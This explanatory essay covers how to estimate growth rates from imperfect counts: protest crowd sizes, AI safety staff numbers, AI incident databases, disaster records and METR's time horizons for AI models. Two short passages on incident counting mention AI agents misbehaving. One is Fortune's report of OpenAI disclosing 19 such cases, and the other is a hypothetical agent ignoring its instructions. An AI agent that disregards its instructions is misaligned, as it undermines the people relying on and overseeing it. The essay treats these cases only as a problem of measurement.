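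The shape of these distributions matters as well as their spread. Police records for Washington in 1982 and 1991 list 3,065 demonstrations, with a median size of 23. The 1 per cent that drew more than 10,000 people accounted for 69 per cent of all demonstrators. Biggs describes such distributions as heavy-tailed, meaning that extremely large values are much more likely than under an exponential distribution. The negative binomial distribution does not have a heavy tail. With a mean of 300 and k = 4, it makes a crowd of 3,000 practically impossible, but a campaign that becomes popular can sometimes draw one. An interval based on the negative binomial may therefore be too narrow even when k is right for ordinary protests.

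A heavy tail also makes averages and totals sensitive to single entries. Biggs found one duplicated entry that raised a year's total of demonstrators by 55 per cent. Fitting the trend to logarithms reduces the influence of a very large event, though an exceptional first or last count can still change the slope considerably.

### How people estimate a crowd

So far the turnouts themselves have been varying. The published numbers contain a further error, because somebody had to estimate the crowd.

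Herbert Jacobs, a journalism professor at Berkeley, devised the standard method of estimating crowd size in the 1960s while watching student protests from an office window. He counted the students in some squares of the plaza's grid and multiplied by the number of squares the crowd filled. The modern version multiplies the crowd's area by its density, which is about one person per square metre in a loose crowd, two in a solid one and four in a very dense one. In *How many were there when it mattered?*, Watson and Yip (2011) calculate the squared relative error of the crowd estimate by adding the squared relative errors in area and density, which assumes the two errors are independent. They put the total error at about 10 per cent with a reasonable photograph.

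Even a rough calculation can rule out some claims. The organisers of a 2011 vigil in Hong Kong's Victoria Park announced 150,000 people, while the police estimated 77,000. The area was 42,000 square metres, and Watson and Yip judged the density to be slightly under two people per square metre, which gives a little less than 84,000. The organisers' figure would have required nearly four people per square metre across the whole site. *How accurate are crowd counts at large events?*, by the British fact-checking organisation Full Fact, applies the same reasoning to the Unite the Kingdom march in London in September 2025, whose organiser claimed three million people. Milad Haghani, a specialist in crowd dynamics, told Full Fact that a crowd that size would have needed a density above 100 people per square metre, and that even 10 per square metre is enough to kill.

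A march is harder to count because people join and leave. Watson and Yip recommend counting at two points and asking a sample of marchers at the second whether they joined before the first. If 20,000 people pass the first point, 24,000 pass the second, and 30 per cent of those at the second joined between the two points, the estimate is 20,000 + 0.3 × 24,000, or 27,200. For Hong Kong's march of 1 July 2006, the method had a relative standard error of about 2 per cent.

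Some estimates disagree because they measure different quantities. For one Hong Kong rally, Monocle reported 50,000 from the organisers, 9,800 from the police and about 30,000 from a university team. The organisers counted everyone who took part during the day, while the police counted the crowd at its peak. The estimates of 300 and 500 for the February 2026 march in London differ in the same way. But different definitions do not explain every disagreement. Ng and Ng report in *Estimates of numbers who marched on Tuesday vary widely* that the organisers of Hong Kong's 1 July march in 2014 averaged the counts of three volunteer teams, getting about 340,000, and then multiplied by 1.5 to allow for people on footpaths and side routes.

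Columbia Journalism Review's *How many really marched in Hong Kong?* (2019) reports another large gap, at a march against extraditions to mainland China. Here it is beside some of the others.

| Event | Organisers | Police | Independent estimate | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Million Man March, Washington, 1995 | 1.5–2 million | 400,000 | 870,000, ± 25% | Watson and Yip |
| Stop the War, London, 2007 | 60,000 | 10,000 | – | Watson and Yip |
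| 1 July march, Hong Kong, 2014 | 510,000 | 98,600 (peak) | 122,000–172,000 | Ng and Ng |
| Extradition march, Hong Kong, 2019 | over 1 million | 240,000 | – | Columbia Journalism Review |
| Pro-Palestine march, London, 2023 | 800,000 | 300,000 | – | Full Fact |
| Unite the Kingdom, London, 2025 | 3 million | up to 150,000 | 60,000–90,000 | Full Fact |

Exaggerating every count by the same factor does not change the estimated growth rate, and neither does a constant rate of detection in an epidemic. Biggs suggests using estimates with a consistent direction of bias, such as the organisers' figures throughout, but this works only if the bias stays constant. Watson and Yip found that Hong Kong organisers had usually claimed two to three times the police figure, but in 2011 the ratio was 3.7. If the ratio rose from 2 to 3.7 over five years, a march of constant size would appear to grow by 13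 per cent a year.

Once each count is accurate to within 10 or 20 per cent, counting more accurately hardly improves a short series. Relative variances add, so a 10 per cent counting error contributes 0.01, while shared shocks with k = 4 contribute 1/k = 0.25. The combined scatter is about 51 per cent, compared with 50 per cent from the shocks alone.

The Crowd Counting Consortium, a project of Harvard Kennedy School and the University of Connecticut, keeps a low and a high estimate for each American protest. Its researchers reported in Waging Nonviolence (2025) that between 919,000 and 1.5 million people took part in the "Hands Off" protests of 5 April 2025, and between 2 and 4.8 million in the No Kings protests of 14 June. The ranges do not overlap, so we can be fairly confident that turnout rose. But the implied doubling time could be anywhere from 29 to 169 days, and that range does not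 allow for differences between the two days that are unrelated to any trend.

These ranges run from the lowest figure in any report to the highest, according to the Crowd Counting Consortium's *Coding Guidelines 2.0*, so they are not confidence intervals. If one newspaper reports "hundreds" and nobody else gives a number, coders enter 200 in both columns, even though the crowd might have been 800. Biggs converts the same word to 300, and mentions another researcher who uses 500. Small protests often get a single vague report, so a narrow range for one of them may reflect only one person's guess. Many small protests have no figure at all. The Consortium's dashboard *US Protest Events* has sizes for about 30 per cent of events since January 2025, and large gatherings are much more likely to have one.

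### When the Poisson model is good enough

Shared shocks multiply the Poisson standard deviation by √(1 + μ/k), so their effect depends on how large the expected count μ is relative to k.

| Average count | k = 4 | k = 40 | k = 400 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.3 times | 1.0 times | 1.0 times |
| 30 | 2.9 times | 1.3 times | 1.0 times |
| 300 | 8.7 times | 2.9 times | 1.3 times |

The two models are practically the same when k is large, as SAS and R's *Example 10.6* also points out, and for small counts even a modest k makes little difference. The Poisson model suits counts of separate events that have no common cause and occur under steady conditions, such as radioactive decays or unrelated accidents across many workplaces. It can also approximate low counts of somewhat connected events. The weekly outbreaks in Sardinia were not independent, because infection spread between farms, but with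 counts between 4 and 14, a k of 10 would make the standard deviation only 18 to 55 per cent larger than the Poisson model's.

The Poisson calculation is still useful for protests, because turnouts are very unlikely to scatter less than it predicts. If attendance rises from 20 to 26, the difference of 6 is smaller than its Poisson standard deviation of √46, or 6.8. The rise is well within chance even if the scatter is only Poisson, so there is no need to estimate k. If attendance rises from 200 to 260, the difference of 60 is almost three times its Poisson standard deviation of 21. But with k = 4, the standard deviation would be about 165, and the rise could easily be chance.

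## What happens when the thing being counted changes?

Definitional drift is any change over time in what people count, how much of it they notice, or who does the counting. It pushes an estimated growth rate in one direction for as long as it lasts, whereas random scatter is as likely to push the rate up as down. The joint march in London, where the count included a second group's supporters, was a small example.

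Let N(t) be the true number at time t and p(t) the share of it that the counters detect. The count they publish is C(t) = p(t) × N(t), and taking logarithms gives

ln C(t) = ln p(t) + ln N(t)

Because slopes add, the observed growth rate r equals the true growth rate plus the growth rate of the share detected. If the true number stays flat while the share detected rises 20 per cent a year, the count also rises 20 per cent a year and doubles every 3.8 years. If both rise 20 per cent a year, the count rises 44 per cent, because adding the rates r multiplies the yearly growth factors (1.2 × 1.2 = 1.44).

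More counts of the same kind do not separate real growth from rising detection. A log-linear fit estimates the sum of the two growth rates, and extra counts only narrow the confidence interval around that sum. If detection rises at a constant percentage rate, it produces a straight line on a logarithmic scale, so the fit looks as good as it would for real growth.

The error from improving detection is limited, because nobody can detect more than 100 per cent of cases. A system that starts by catching 5 per cent of cases can improve by 20 per cent a year for 16 years, but one that starts at 50 per cent can do so for less than four. If a source caught half of all cases at the start of a decade, better detection can have added at most (ln 2)/10, or about 7 per cent a year, to the estimated growth rate over that decade. The error from a widening definition has no such limit, because the new definition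 brings in things that were not part of N.

Sometimes the change comes in one step, as when a database adopts a broader rule. In a long, evenly spaced series covering T years, a step halfway through that multiplies all later counts by c raises the fitted rate by 1.5 × (ln c)/T. Doubling the scope in the middle of a ten-year series therefore adds about 11 per cent a year. Unlike a single odd count, a step affects the fitted rate most in the middle of the series and less towards either end, because a step in the middle raises half the points relative to the other half.

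### Sixteen years of data from one survey

*AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (McAleese, 2025) estimates how many people work on AI safety, the field that tries to keep AI systems from causing serious harm. It counts full-time equivalents (FTEs), each equal to one full-time job. McAleese's 2022 estimate was about 400 FTEs, with 300 in technical research and 100 in policy, advocacy and other non-technical work. The 2025 estimate was 1,100, with 600 in technical research and 500 in non-technical work. Over three years, that is growth of 40 per cent a year and a doubling time of about two years.

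The same analysis also fitted exponential curves to the technical side from 2010 to 2025. These gave much slower growth, at 24 per cent a year for the number of organisations and 21 per cent for FTEs. The gap exists partly because the non-technical side grew faster and this fit covers a longer period, but much of it comes from how McAleese made the counts.

McAleese searched for organisations with Google and an AI research tool, then visited their websites. McAleese estimated staff numbers from team pages, LinkedIn profiles and published work, and described the final figure as "an intuitive guess based on this information". The list also records the year each organisation started and, where relevant, closed. McAleese applied each organisation's 2025 staff count to every year since its founding, so Google DeepMind contributes 30 technical safety FTEs from 2010, the year the company began.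 All sixteen yearly points on the graph therefore use staff figures from a single survey in 2025.

One reader who remembered the field in 2015 thought the estimate of about 50 for that year was too high, and would have guessed 30 at most. McAleese agreed, and blamed the error on assuming that organisations stayed the same size. The 2022 analysis instead assumed that an organisation starts with one person and grows by equal steps to its current size. Applying both rules to the technical organisations on the 2025 list shows how much the choice affects the estimates.

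| Source of the past figures | FTEs in 2015 | In 2022 | In 2025 | Yearly growth, 2022–2025 | Fitted yearly growth, 2010–2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 staff in every year | 56 | 386 | 604 | 16% | 21% |
| One person at founding, then equal steps | 25 | 158 | 604 | 56% | 29% |
| McAleese's estimates at the time | – | 300 | 604 | 26% | – |

The second rule matches the reader's memory of 2015, but its figure for 2022 is about half of what McAleese estimated that year, when the team pages were current. The first rule probably gives too high a figure for both years. Because the 2022 estimate came from a shorter list of organisations, the number of technical staff that year was probably between 300 and 386, which puts growth since then at 16 to 26 per cent a year and makes the 56 per cent hard to believe.

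For the whole field, technical and non-technical, the constant-size rule gives 680 FTEs in 2022 instead of 400. Starting from 680, the field grows 17 per cent a year to 2025 and doubles every 4.4 years instead of every two. So up to half of the apparent growth could come from a longer list and a new rule, though the constant-size rule overstates this effect because it counts young organisations at their full size.

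The change in the list also complicates McAleese's check of the earlier work. The 2022 model predicted 484 technical FTEs for 2025, about 20 per cent below the new figure of 604. Some of that gap may be real growth that the model did not predict, and some comes from organisations that existed in 2022 but were not on the old list.

### Who is missing from the list

Only three of the technical organisations have a closing date, and all three closed in 2024. It seems unlikely that a field of small, young groups had no failures before that. A group that closed in 2019, for example, may be missing from the data because its website is gone.

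Suppose organisations close at a steady rate h a year, and a search in 2025 finds only the survivors. An organisation active in year t has survived until 2025 with probability e^(−h(2025−t)). This is the detection share for year t, and it grows at the rate h, so the measured growth rate is the true rate plus h. If 5 per cent of organisations closed each year and the list included none of them, the 24 per cent growth in organisations would really be about 18 per cent.

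New organisations can be missing too, because they take time to become known. Another reader noticed that McAleese's revisions to past years had all been upwards, and suggested from this that the present count might be too low by a factor of 1.5 to 2. McAleese replied that the longer list and the change of staffing rule could explain the revisions. If the reader was right and searches always miss the same share of recent arrivals, it is fair to compare a 2022 count made that year with a 2025 count made that year. Using a later, better-researched count for 2022 instead would understate growth.

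The count also depends on who is considered part of the field. McAleese included company teams that work full-time on technical safety or on interpretability, the study of what happens inside AI models, and estimated their size partly from their published research. The estimates were 30 people at Google DeepMind, 40 at Anthropic, 15 at OpenAI and 5 at Meta, for a total of 90, or 15 per cent of the technical field. One reader thought DeepMind's team had more than 40. McAleese acknowledged that many other employees might work on safety some of the time. If a later count included them and doubled the company total to 180, estimated growth since 2022 under the constant-size rule would rise from 16 to 22 per cent a year, even if nobody had changed jobs.

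Columnists face the same difficulty. Olson (2026), in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don't*, used a rough estimate to suggest that the people focused on making AI safe might fit on one transatlantic flight. That could be true of dedicated safety teams but not of everyone whose work bears on safety.

At non-technical organisations the boundary is even less clear. An employee of the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, a Cambridge institute that McAleese credited with 25 FTEs, thought that perhaps a quarter of its work concerned the governance of highly advanced AI. A researcher at the Center for Human-Compatible AI in Berkeley put its technical safety staff at about 18, while the list had 10. These errors matter little for the growth rate if each organisation's error stays the same from year to year, but a new compiler who defined the field differently would change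 many of them at once.

McAleese also cited growth in the number of researchers on Google Scholar who listed AI governance among their interests, from 45 in 2022 to more than 300 by 2025. This implies a doubling time of about 13 months, far shorter than either estimate for staff. But researchers choose these labels themselves, so the count reflects the label's popularity as well as the size of the field. Someone who had worked on technology policy for years could add the label once the phrase became fashionable.

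### Company headcounts

A company knows whom it employs, so its headcount should be free of most of these problems. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reached 5,300 Employees as Revenue per Employee Topped $6.6 Million* (2026) cites the registration filing for Anthropic's stock-market listing, which lists about 940 employees at the end of 2024 and about 5,300 on 30 September 2026. Headcount grew 5.6-fold in those 21 months, doubling every 8.4 months. Pasricha reported in *The Hiring Boom at AI Companies* that Anthropic had earlier grown from 85 employees to 300 within one year, apparently 2023.

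Growth from 85 staff at the start of 2023 to 5,300 in September 2026 implies a doubling time of 7.5 months. One count comes from a reporter and the other from a legal filing, so they may not cover the same people. But even if the early count missed half the staff, the doubling time would only lengthen to 9.1 months, because a factor of two is small compared with a 62-fold increase. The AI safety field grew less than threefold from 2022 to 2025, so a similar correction could remove most of that increase.

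These numbers also show that constant staffing is a poor assumption for a fast-growing company. McAleese's list gives Anthropic 40 safety FTEs in every year since 2021, which would have been nearly half of its employees at the start of 2023.

Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI, collects staff counts for leading AI companies from company statements and press reports. It looks for full-time, permanent employees but warns that the data are "not necessarily measured consistently". For Google it uses the staff of Google DeepMind, which is not directly comparable with OpenAI's staff because many OpenAI employees are in support roles, and Google may not count people in equivalent jobs as AI staff. Epoch AI marks four of its 51 staff counts for exclusion from the main graph, usually because they are not comparable with the others.

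A series of counts can easily mix different quantities. Epoch's oldest OpenAI figure, 52 for 2016, comes from a tax form that asks for the number of individuals employed during the calendar year. Someone who joined in February and left in June belongs in that total but not in a headcount for 31 December. At a small organisation with high turnover, the two could differ a good deal.

According to Epoch AI, a published staff count may describe the company as it was months earlier. When the staff doubles every 8.4 months, a three-month-old figure is 22 per cent too low. If all reports were equally late, the estimated growth rate would still be correct, but a series that begins with stale press reports and ends with a filing that gives the date of its count will overstate growth.

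Switching data sources can distort the estimate even more. *Trends in Economic Inputs to AI* found that staff numbers at some AI companies at least doubled every year, using data from market-research firms that do not publish their methods. From the end of 2023, these firms' figures for OpenAI were about twice those in press reports. The press figures show OpenAI's staff growing by about 70 per cent a year. An analyst who started a two-year series with the press figure and ended it with the market-research figure would calculate growth of 140 per cent a year.

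### Incidents that somebody has to report

Unlike an employee on a payroll, an accident involving an AI system enters a public count only if somebody notices it, publishes a report and passes it on. The AI Incident Database, a public collection of harms and near-harms from AI systems, relies on people submitting reports, most of them news articles, which editors group into incidents. The editors must decide whether a hundred fake videos of one politician count as one incident or a hundred.

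Stanford University's AI Index, an annual report on AI, publishes yearly totals from this database. The 2024 edition gave 123 incidents for 2023. The 2025 edition gave 233 for 2024, 56.4 per cent more than in 2023, which implies a 2023 total of 149. The total for 2023 had therefore grown by about a fifth between editions, presumably as late reports came in.

The published 56 per cent therefore compares a 2023 total that included an extra year of additions with a 2024 total that did not. Comparing the first editions of the two totals, 123 and 233, gives a rise of 89 per cent. This comparison is fairer if the database's editors worked equally fast in both years, but 89 per cent is too high if they had become quicker at adding new cases. It is not possible to tell from either figure how much of the rise came from more harm, wider use of AI, or journalists starting to look for cases.

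When a company reports on itself, the count depends on its disclosure policy. *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents…* (Fortune, 2026) reported that by mid-October OpenAI had published 19 cases of its AI agents misbehaving, most of them from May or June. A plot by publication date would show misbehaviour rising into the autumn, while a plot by date of occurrence would show it peaking in early summer and then falling. The disclosure policy could have produced both patterns, since the company may have searched some months harder than others and may still have been investigating cases from the autumn. A growth rate fitted to these 19 cases would therefore be unreliable.

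Researchers who collect examples of misbehaviour from social media can at least measure attention. Suppose posts describing an AI agent that ignored its instructions rise fivefold in six months, while all posts about AI agents rise threefold. The share of posts that describe misbehaviour has risen by a factor of about 1.7. Using the share corrects for the growth in posts about agents overall, but not for people becoming readier to post about this kind of failure after a famous case. It also overcorrects if people talk about agents more because the agents misbehave more.

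### Fifty years of recorded disasters

Disaster researchers have faced this problem for decades. EM-DAT, an international disaster database belonging to the Centre for Research on the Epidemiology of Disasters in Belgium, includes an event if at least ten people died, at least a hundred were affected, or the authorities declared an emergency or appealed for international help. The centre set up the database in 1988 and reconstructed earlier years afterwards. According to its documentation, reporting bias is a particular problem in the data from before 2000.

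In *The Human Cost of Disasters* (2020), the centre and the United Nations Office for Disaster Risk Reduction compared two twenty-year periods.

| Type of disaster | 1980–1999 | 2000–2019 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Floods | 1,389 | 3,254 | 2.3 |
| Storms | 1,457 | 2,043 | 1.4 |
| Extreme temperatures | 130 | 432 | 3.3 |
| Earthquakes | 445 | 552 | 1.2 |
| All natural hazards | 4,212 | 7,348 | 1.7 |

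Earthquakes are useful here because a warmer climate does not cause them. Their count still rose by 24 per cent. This increase of 107 is more than three times its standard deviation, which is too much for Poisson scatter. Better recording is one explanation. Another is that the world's population was about a third larger in the second period, so more earthquakes struck places where they could kill ten people.

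Dividing the other ratios by 1.24 roughly corrects for both influences and reduces the overall increase from 74 to 41 per cent. But this assumes that flood recording improved only as much as earthquake recording. Seismometers could already detect large earthquakes anywhere in the world in 1980, whereas a flood in a remote valley had to be reported by a local official or reporter. Heatwaves are even harder to record, because officials usually have to infer the deaths from mortality statistics, and many countries do not try.

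Because EM-DAT can't record more than all of the qualifying disasters, better recording could account for the entire rise only if the database had missed at least 43 per cent of them in the earlier period. A gap that large is easy to imagine for small floods in poor countries, but not for disasters that killed thousands. Recorded deaths hardly changed, rising from 1.19 million to 1.23 million. Death totals are less sensitive to detection because a few enormous events, which nobody could have missed, account for so many of the deaths. But they are a poor guide to how often disasters happen, both because those few events dominate the totals and because deaths fall when warnings and buildings improve.

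### Repairing a series

The simplest fix is to use the same sources every year. An analyst might count AI accidents only in the same five newspapers, so that new databases and websites cannot add to the total, although the newspapers' interest in AI can still change. For a research field, a fixed list of organisations works less well because it misses growth from new ones. Organisations that started after 2022 account for 40 per cent of the technical FTEs in McAleese's 2025 list, and a panel chosen in 2022 would have missed them.

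If the method has to change, it helps to count at least one period both ways and use the ratio between the two results to rescale the older counts. McAleese's figures for 2022, 400 under the old method and 680 under the new, don't give a clean ratio, because the list of organisations and the staffing rule changed together and the 680 contains no staff numbers from 2022. Archived team pages from that year would allow a cleaner one. Any error in the ratio carries over to every rescaled count. A ratio that is 10 per cent out shifts the estimated growth rate by about 3 percentage points a year in a three-year comparison, and by about 1 point a year over ten years.

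Dividing a count by a measure of exposure gives a rate, such as disasters per million people or AI accidents per billion hours of use. The rate can fall while the total rises, and a policymaker may need either one. The definitions used in exposure data also change over time, and dividing by exposure doesn't correct for unreported accidents.

Where old records survive, it is better to recount the whole past under one rule. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, did this for AI jobs. It defined AI development work, trained a classifier to recognise it, and ran the classifier on American job postings from January 2010 to February 2026, finding about 1.6 million that matched. Because one classifier labelled every posting, changes in staff or in their judgement partway through can't distort the series. But the classifier may recognise the vocabulary of recent adverts better than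 that of 2010, and the share of jobs that employers advertise online may have changed. Postings are also a weak guide to headcount because, as Epoch AI points out in an analysis of AI companies' vacancies, they describe the roles a company wants to fill, not the staff it has.

Capture–recapture tries to measure the detection share itself. Ecologists developed it for animals: catch some fish, mark them, release them, and see what share of a second catch carries marks. For organisations, two people can compile lists separately. Suppose one finds 70, the other finds 60, and 42 appear on both. The first person found 42 of the second person's 60, or 70 per cent. If that person found the same share of all organisations, the total is 70 / 0.7 = 100. In general the estimate is

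N = n₁ × n₂ / m

where n₁ and n₂ are the lengths of the lists and m is the number of names they share. With these numbers the 95 per cent interval runs from about 90 to 110.

The calculation assumes that appearing on one list makes an organisation no more likely to appear on the other. Well-known groups are easy for everyone to find, and two people who use the same search engine will miss the same obscure ones. The lists then overlap too much, and the estimated total is too low. Databases of AI accidents share this weakness, since most of them depend on the news and so miss accidents that no journalist covered.

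A constant bias does not affect the growth rate, so random error matters more here. If two totals taken three years apart each have an interval of plus or minus 10 per cent, true growth of 20 per cent a year would come out at about 15 to 26 per cent.

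## Can benchmark scores carry a growth rate?

A benchmark for AI models can avoid most definitional drift, because every model faces the same questions. But a score cannot exceed 100 per cent, so one that starts at 5 per cent can double only four times. After that its growth has to slow, even if the models keep improving as fast as before. A score of zero can also be misleading, since a model that fails every hard question on a benchmark may answer thousands of easier ones correctly.

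Converting scores into odds removes the ceiling. Someone who gets 6 out of 10 on a maths test has odds of 6 to 4, and someone who gets 4 out of 10 has odds of 4 to 6. The first person is 1.5 times as good by raw score and 2.25 times as good by odds. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, uses this example to argue that neither number measures how much better the first person is at maths. A degree Celsius is always the same amount of warming, but nobody has shown that an extra mark, or a doubling of the odds, is always the same amount of mathematical ability.

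Lewis makes the same argument about every measure of AI ability. A test score is linked to the skill being tested, which is linked to what we care about. Both links can be loose if we only want to know which of two models is better, but they must be very tight if we want to know how much better. They are tight for sprinting, where someone who takes 20 seconds to run 100 metres is about half as fast as a professional, but loose for football, because running twice as fast doesn't make anyone twice as good a player.

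The Epoch Capabilities Index combines about 50 benchmarks into one number, but the percentage growth in that number depends on the choice of scale. Epoch AI first gave GPT-5 a score of 2.7 and now gives it 150, because it changed the scale. A rise from 150 to 165 looks like growth of 10 per cent. If Epoch AI subtracted 100 from every score, the index would contain the same information, but the same rise would be 30 per cent. The size of each step also depends on the curve that converts benchmark scores into ability. With the usual S-shaped logistic curve, going from 89 to 99 per cent is a step six times as large as going from 50 to 60. With a straight line the two steps are equal, and according to Lewis the two kinds of curve fit the benchmark data about equally well.

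A growth rate therefore needs a quantity with a real zero and units that keep their size. Human working time has both.

### How METR builds a time horizon

METR, a non-profit, tests AI models on software tasks and reports the results as time horizons. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, by the statisticians Nguyen and Fithian (2026), describes the procedure. Version 1.1 of Time Horizon has 228 tasks, ranging from single steps that take seconds to tasks that take up to 30 hours. A program marks each attempt as a success or a failure.

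Software engineers first make timed attempts at the tasks, typically about four per task. METR discards the failed attempts and takes the geometric mean of the successful times, which averages their logarithms, so times of 1, 2 and 4 hours give a task length of 2 hours. For 29 per cent of the tasks, METR had no usable times, often because too few people succeeded, so an expert supplied the task length instead.

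Each AI model then tries each task several times, usually eight. METR fits a logistic curve to the results, which can be written as

P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

where t is the length of the task, h is the model's time horizon and β sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the fraction is 1/2. METR picks the h and β that make the model's actual successes and failures most likely, giving less weight to each task that belongs to a large family of similar ones.

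Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, has an h of about 12 hours, and a β of 0.6 roughly reproduces METR's curve for it. With these values, the formula gives a 98 per cent chance of success on a one-minute task, 82 per cent on a one-hour task and 30 per cent on a 48-hour task. Setting P to 0.8 and solving for t gives the task length at which the model succeeds 80 per cent of the time, which is h × (1/4)^(1/β), or about 1 hour 10 minutes.

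The last step is a log-linear fit of the leading models' horizons against their release dates. In a January note from METR (2026), Thomas Kwa, one of the method's main authors, put the long-run doubling time at 6 to 7 months. Fits to recent models alone give shorter doubling times. As Nguyen and Fithian point out, the horizons are calculated without using release dates, so the method does not force the points onto a straight line.

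### What doubles when a horizon doubles?

Lewis noticed that METR's horizons add little information to the raw scores. Each doubling of the horizon corresponds to a rise of about 6 percentage points in the score on the whole set of tasks, so when the score rises steadily, the horizon grows exponentially.

The spacing of the tasks explains the 6 points. From 1 second to 30 hours is a factor of 108,000, or 16.7 doublings. If METR's tasks are spread evenly over those doublings, each doubling contains 1/16.7, or 6 per cent, of the tasks, and a model whose horizon doubles will get about that many more right. A suite with mostly long tasks would give different scores but should give roughly the same horizons, because the logistic curve depends much more on how often a model succeeds at each length than on how many tasks have that length. This is an advantage of horizons over scores, even though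 the two are nearly interchangeable on this suite.

Lewis also argues that treating minutes of horizon as a measure of ability leads to absurd conclusions. Claude Opus 4.5 has a horizon of 293 minutes and Opus 4.6 has one of 719, so by that measure the step between them would be larger than all earlier progress in AI combined.

But any quantity that more than doubles in one step grows more in that step than in all the steps before it. PauseAI's count rose from 75 to 300 between two protests, and this isn't absurd because the claim is only about the number of people. The Opus 4.6 example refutes the claim that the model is more than twice as capable, but not the claim that its horizon is more than twice as long.

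Lewis suggests that the two statements differ because people take exponentially longer over tasks as the tasks get harder for them. Steady gains in ability would then appear as exponential growth in horizons. If that is right, a task's length depends on who does it, and a two-hour task for one group of engineers could take another group one hour or four. An exponential trend in horizons then describes how long certain people take over the tasks that models can do. It can still support a forecast of when models will manage week-long tasks of the same kind, but it can't show that intelligence is growing exponentially.

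### Few tasks at the top of the scale

*I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives a 95 per cent interval of 5.3 to 66 hours for Opus 4.6. The upper end is 12.5 times the lower, or 3.6 doublings. At one doubling every seven months, the interval for this one model covers about two years of progress.

The suite had only 19 tasks with estimated lengths above 8 hours. Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least some of the time and four reliably. No task was longer than 30 hours, so the suite could not show where the model's success rate would fall towards zero. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) says that the tasks behind the original horizons mostly took people 8 hours or less, which is why METR had added longer ones for Time Horizon 1.1. According to *How to game the METR plot*, a December 2025 blog post, only 14 tasks before that update were in the range of lengths that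 mattered for leading models, and one or two extra successes could raise a horizon considerably.

To calculate the interval, METR repeatedly draws task families, tasks and attempts at random from the real ones, allowing repeats, and refits the curve each time. The middle 95 per cent of the results form the interval. It therefore reflects the chance involved in which tasks were in the suite, but not errors in the task lengths or the choice of a logistic curve, which Alexander Barry examined in a March 2026 note from METR.

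| Analysis of Claude Opus 4.6 | Time horizon |
|---|---|
| METR's standard method | 11 h 59 min |
| Counting every attempt at a task under 15 minutes as a success | about 9 h |
| Correcting for errors in task lengths | 7 h 38 min |
| Using only tasks that are not public | 7 h 11 min |
| Using only those tasks, and correcting for errors in their lengths | 5 h 20 min |

The second row looks paradoxical because a better record gives a shorter horizon. The logistic curve predicts almost certain success on very short tasks, so even a few careless failures there make the whole curve shallower. Without those failures, the curve is steeper and falls to 50 per cent at a shorter task length.

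Leaving out the public tasks lowers the horizon by 40 per cent. Barry traced almost all of this drop to a few research-engineering problems on which Opus 4.6 did far better than Opus 4.5. On one of them, the success rate rose from zero to 100 per cent. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on the public tasks, and simple checks found no sign that the model had memorised them. Barry concluded that the high scores were probably genuine and that a handful of tasks can change a horizon substantially.

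The errors in task lengths are large. Barry estimates that 80 per cent of single timed attempts fall within a factor of 3 of the true length, and 80 per cent of expert estimates within a factor of 4. The lengths of the longest tasks in the suite are especially likely to be overestimated, because a task can reach the top of the list by being long or by having a large upward error. The correction in the table comes from deliberately adding more error, measuring how much the horizon changes, and extrapolating back to zero error. Barry could not rule out a true reduction in the horizon of anywhere from zero to 60 per cent.

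Repeating each task does not make up for having few tasks. If a model's attempts at the same task were independent, about 60 per cent of the sets of attempts would be all successes or all failures, but Nguyen and Fithian found that 83 per cent were. This is another case of overdispersion, so eight attempts by one model at one task provide less information than eight independent observations.

METR's staff treat the individual figures as approximate. For Opus 4.5, METR published a horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes, with an interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes, and Kwa wrote "I really have no idea" whether the true value was 3.5 or 6.5 hours. Comparisons between models are somewhat more precise because the models attempt the same tasks and so share many errors.

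METR stopped adding models to the old plot in May 2026. In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presented evaluations of public models on an updated suite. The new suite includes tasks that take people far longer than the old ones did, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). This eases the shortage of long tasks but also changes what METR counts, so joining the two series requires models that have attempted both suites.

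### Why the slope can be right when the level is wrong

If every task really takes half as long as METR recorded, every model's horizon is also half as long, but the growth rate stays the same. Likewise, an epidemic's measured growth rate doesn't change when a constant share of cases goes undetected.

An error that grows with the length of the task does change the slope. Let L be the true length of a task, and suppose METR records c × L^k. A model with a true horizon of h then gets a recorded horizon of c × h^k, whose logarithm is

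ln c + k ln h

The constant c affects only the level, but k multiplies the growth rate. If k is above 1, METR's scale exaggerates the differences between short and long tasks, and the true doubling time is k times the recorded one.

The wide range of task lengths limits how much errors in the recorded human times distort the doubling time. Suppose the recorded times are right for one-second tasks and five times too long for 30-hour tasks, with the error growing steadily in between. The recorded times then span 1.16 times as many doublings as the true times, so a recorded doubling time of 7 months should be 8.1 months. Kwa makes this argument for the long-run trend, and accepts that it is weaker for short periods. If horizons rise from 1 hour to 5 hours in a year, the recorded doubling time is 5.2 months. But if the times for five-hour tasks are overestimated by a factor of 2 relative to those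 for one-hour tasks, horizons rose only 2.5-fold, and the doubling time is 9.1 months. Kwa's colleague Tom Cunningham pointed out that most of the longer tasks have no measured human times, so METR could be misjudging how much growth sped up in 2025.

In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, the blogger ErnestScribbler (2026) tested how errors in the human times affect the horizons and the doubling time. He or she allowed for tasks that few people had attempted, tasks that nobody had completed, and failed attempts, and carried the added uncertainty through to both estimates. The doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent in every version, which is under three weeks on a doubling time of 7 months.

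The horizons were less stable. An error the size of the typical difference between two people would shift them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Including the failed attempts raised them by 28 to 47 per cent, because someone who gives up after five hours has shown that the task can take longer than that. METR leaves failures out because, according to Kwa, people often failed for reasons unrelated to the task. Even if the oldest models' horizons rose by 28 per cent and the newest by 47, the gap between them would widen by only a fifth of a doubling, which is why the slope hardly moved.

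ErnestScribbler could not test whether the better engineers attempted the harder tasks. If they did, the recorded times for long tasks are too short compared with those for short tasks. That would make k less than 1, and horizons measured against the same people throughout would have doubled faster than METR reports.

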